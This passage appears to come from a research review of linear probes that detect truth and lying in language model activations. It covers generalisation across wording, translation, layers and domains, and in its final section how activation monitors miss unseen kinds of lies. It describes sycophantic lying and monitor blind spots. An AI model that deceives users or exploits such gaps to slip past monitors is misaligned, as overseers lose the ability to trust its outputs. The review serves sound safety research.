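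Their general measure of whether a model has learned the structure of a domain also has limits. It involves fine-tuning the model on small artificial tasks and checking whether inputs with the same underlying state get the same answer. For the board game Othello, a transformer trained on game records scored 0.70, no better than an untrained one at 0.71. Yet the transformer trained on game records had evidently learned something about the board that transferred to a new question. After further training to judge which player had more pieces on the board, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the transformer that had not seen game records.

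### True and false statements

In language models, researchers can test one concept across many kinds of text. If a linear probe can separate activations for true statements from those for false ones, its weights define a "truth direction" in latent space. If the model uses a single encoding of truth, this direction should separate true statements from false ones whatever their topic or wording.

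Some probes transfer well to new kinds of statements, and surface wording cannot account for their accuracy. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with classifiers that receive only the words. After training on statements about cities, the word-only classifier was at chance on negated statements about Spanish–English translations, while probes on two Llama 2 models were 96% and 99% accurate.

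*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found a direction that separated honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the questions or translated them into another language and back, the direction's AUROC fell nearly to chance, at 52–59%. But they had fine-tuned these models on incorrect answers, so the direction may reflect that training rather than a general concept of honesty.

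A probe that fails on new wording may just be a poor probe. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, addressed this by training new probes on each altered set of statements. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. In Llama 3.1 8B, true and false statements were easy to separate in their original form (AUROC of at least 96%) but became harder to separate as the text grew more unusual. Translation also made them considerably harder to separate, but negation had almost no effect.

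A model that encoded truth differently in each format would still do well on this test, because the probe is retrained for each one. The decline therefore suggests that the activations carry less information about truth, not that they encode it differently in each format. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since a typo can make a name unrecognisable and a machine translation can be wrong. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) describes a more encouraging study of translated text, in which a detector of false answers transferred well from English to French, Bangla and Amharic. That detector used activations from many layers, which may have made it less fragile.

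Whether a truth probe works on new kinds of statement depends heavily on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". At layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, these probes ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. Unrelated encodings would give about 0.5, so a score near 0 means the probes detected something common to both kinds of statement, perhaps whether the city and country belong together. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same statements also worked on negated ones.

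Transfer also depends on the prompt. A probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to factual statements until the prompt asked the model to assess the statement, which raised the probe's average AUROC to 96%. The model may not compute whether a statement is true unless the task requires it. Probes still did worse on harder statements. On claims about how many of five cities are in a given country, a probe trained on such claims reached 82%, but one trained on lists of two cities reached only 57%. The gap could reflect fracture, but Poulis and colleagues note that a model can check two cities without counting, so the two tasks may not require the same concept.

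### Shared and separate truth directions

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes trained on one kind of truth work on others in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on one another's statements. They failed on sycophantic lies (AUROC of about 55%), in which the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the domains together worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists, though probes trained on one domain may miss it.

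A joint probe can succeed even when the model's internal concept is fractured. Suppose a model encodes whether a statement is factually true in one latent coordinate, with +1 for true and −1 for false, and encodes whether a reply to a user is honest in a second coordinate in the same way. Each coordinate is 0 in the other domain. A probe trained on facts uses only the first coordinate and performs at chance on replies to users. A probe trained on both domains adds the coordinates and is always right, even though the two encodings are unconnected. A better test would leave one domain out of the joint training and check whether the probe works there.

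Ying and colleagues found further evidence for a shared encoding. After they removed the general direction from the activations, they found another that worked in every domain, and then several more. In the two-coordinate example, removing the sum would leave only the difference, which ranks one domain correctly and the other backwards. Finding several general directions therefore makes complete separation less likely, although a model with many redundant encodings could still produce the same result.

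The shared encoding may have little influence on what the model writes. Pushing activations along a direction specific to one domain made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing them along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. So a probe can find a sound general concept that the model does not use.

### What this means for activation monitors

An activation monitor is a probe that runs alongside a model and raises an alarm when the activations suggest, for example, that the model is lying. It is appealing because it does not depend on the model's own account of what it is doing. But it has to work on kinds of lies that were absent from its training data, and a fall in AUROC from 95% to 55% would make it nearly useless without any sign of the change in its output. If the scores for lies and for honest statements follow bell curves of equal width, and the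 monitor is allowed to flag 5% of honest statements, it would catch about 75% of lies at an AUROC of 95% and about 7% at 55%.

Further training of the model can also weaken a monitor. Ying and colleagues compared base models, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to act as chat assistants. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 74% in the base version of Llama 70B and 62% in the chat version. They trained new probes for each version, so a probe carried over from the base version to the chat version might do even worse.

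Some probe failures are easy to fix. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed phrase to the end of every conversation improved transfer considerably. The model had kept information about the lie, and the added phrase made it easier for the probe to detect.

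Fracture would be harder to deal with. If each kind of deception had its own encoding, developers would need examples of every kind, and success on known kinds would be weak evidence of success on new ones. The results for Llama 3.3 70B are more encouraging, because probes transferred between many kinds of truth. But training on a broad mixture worked only when the mixture included sycophantic lies, and developers cannot collect examples of a form of deception they have not thought of.
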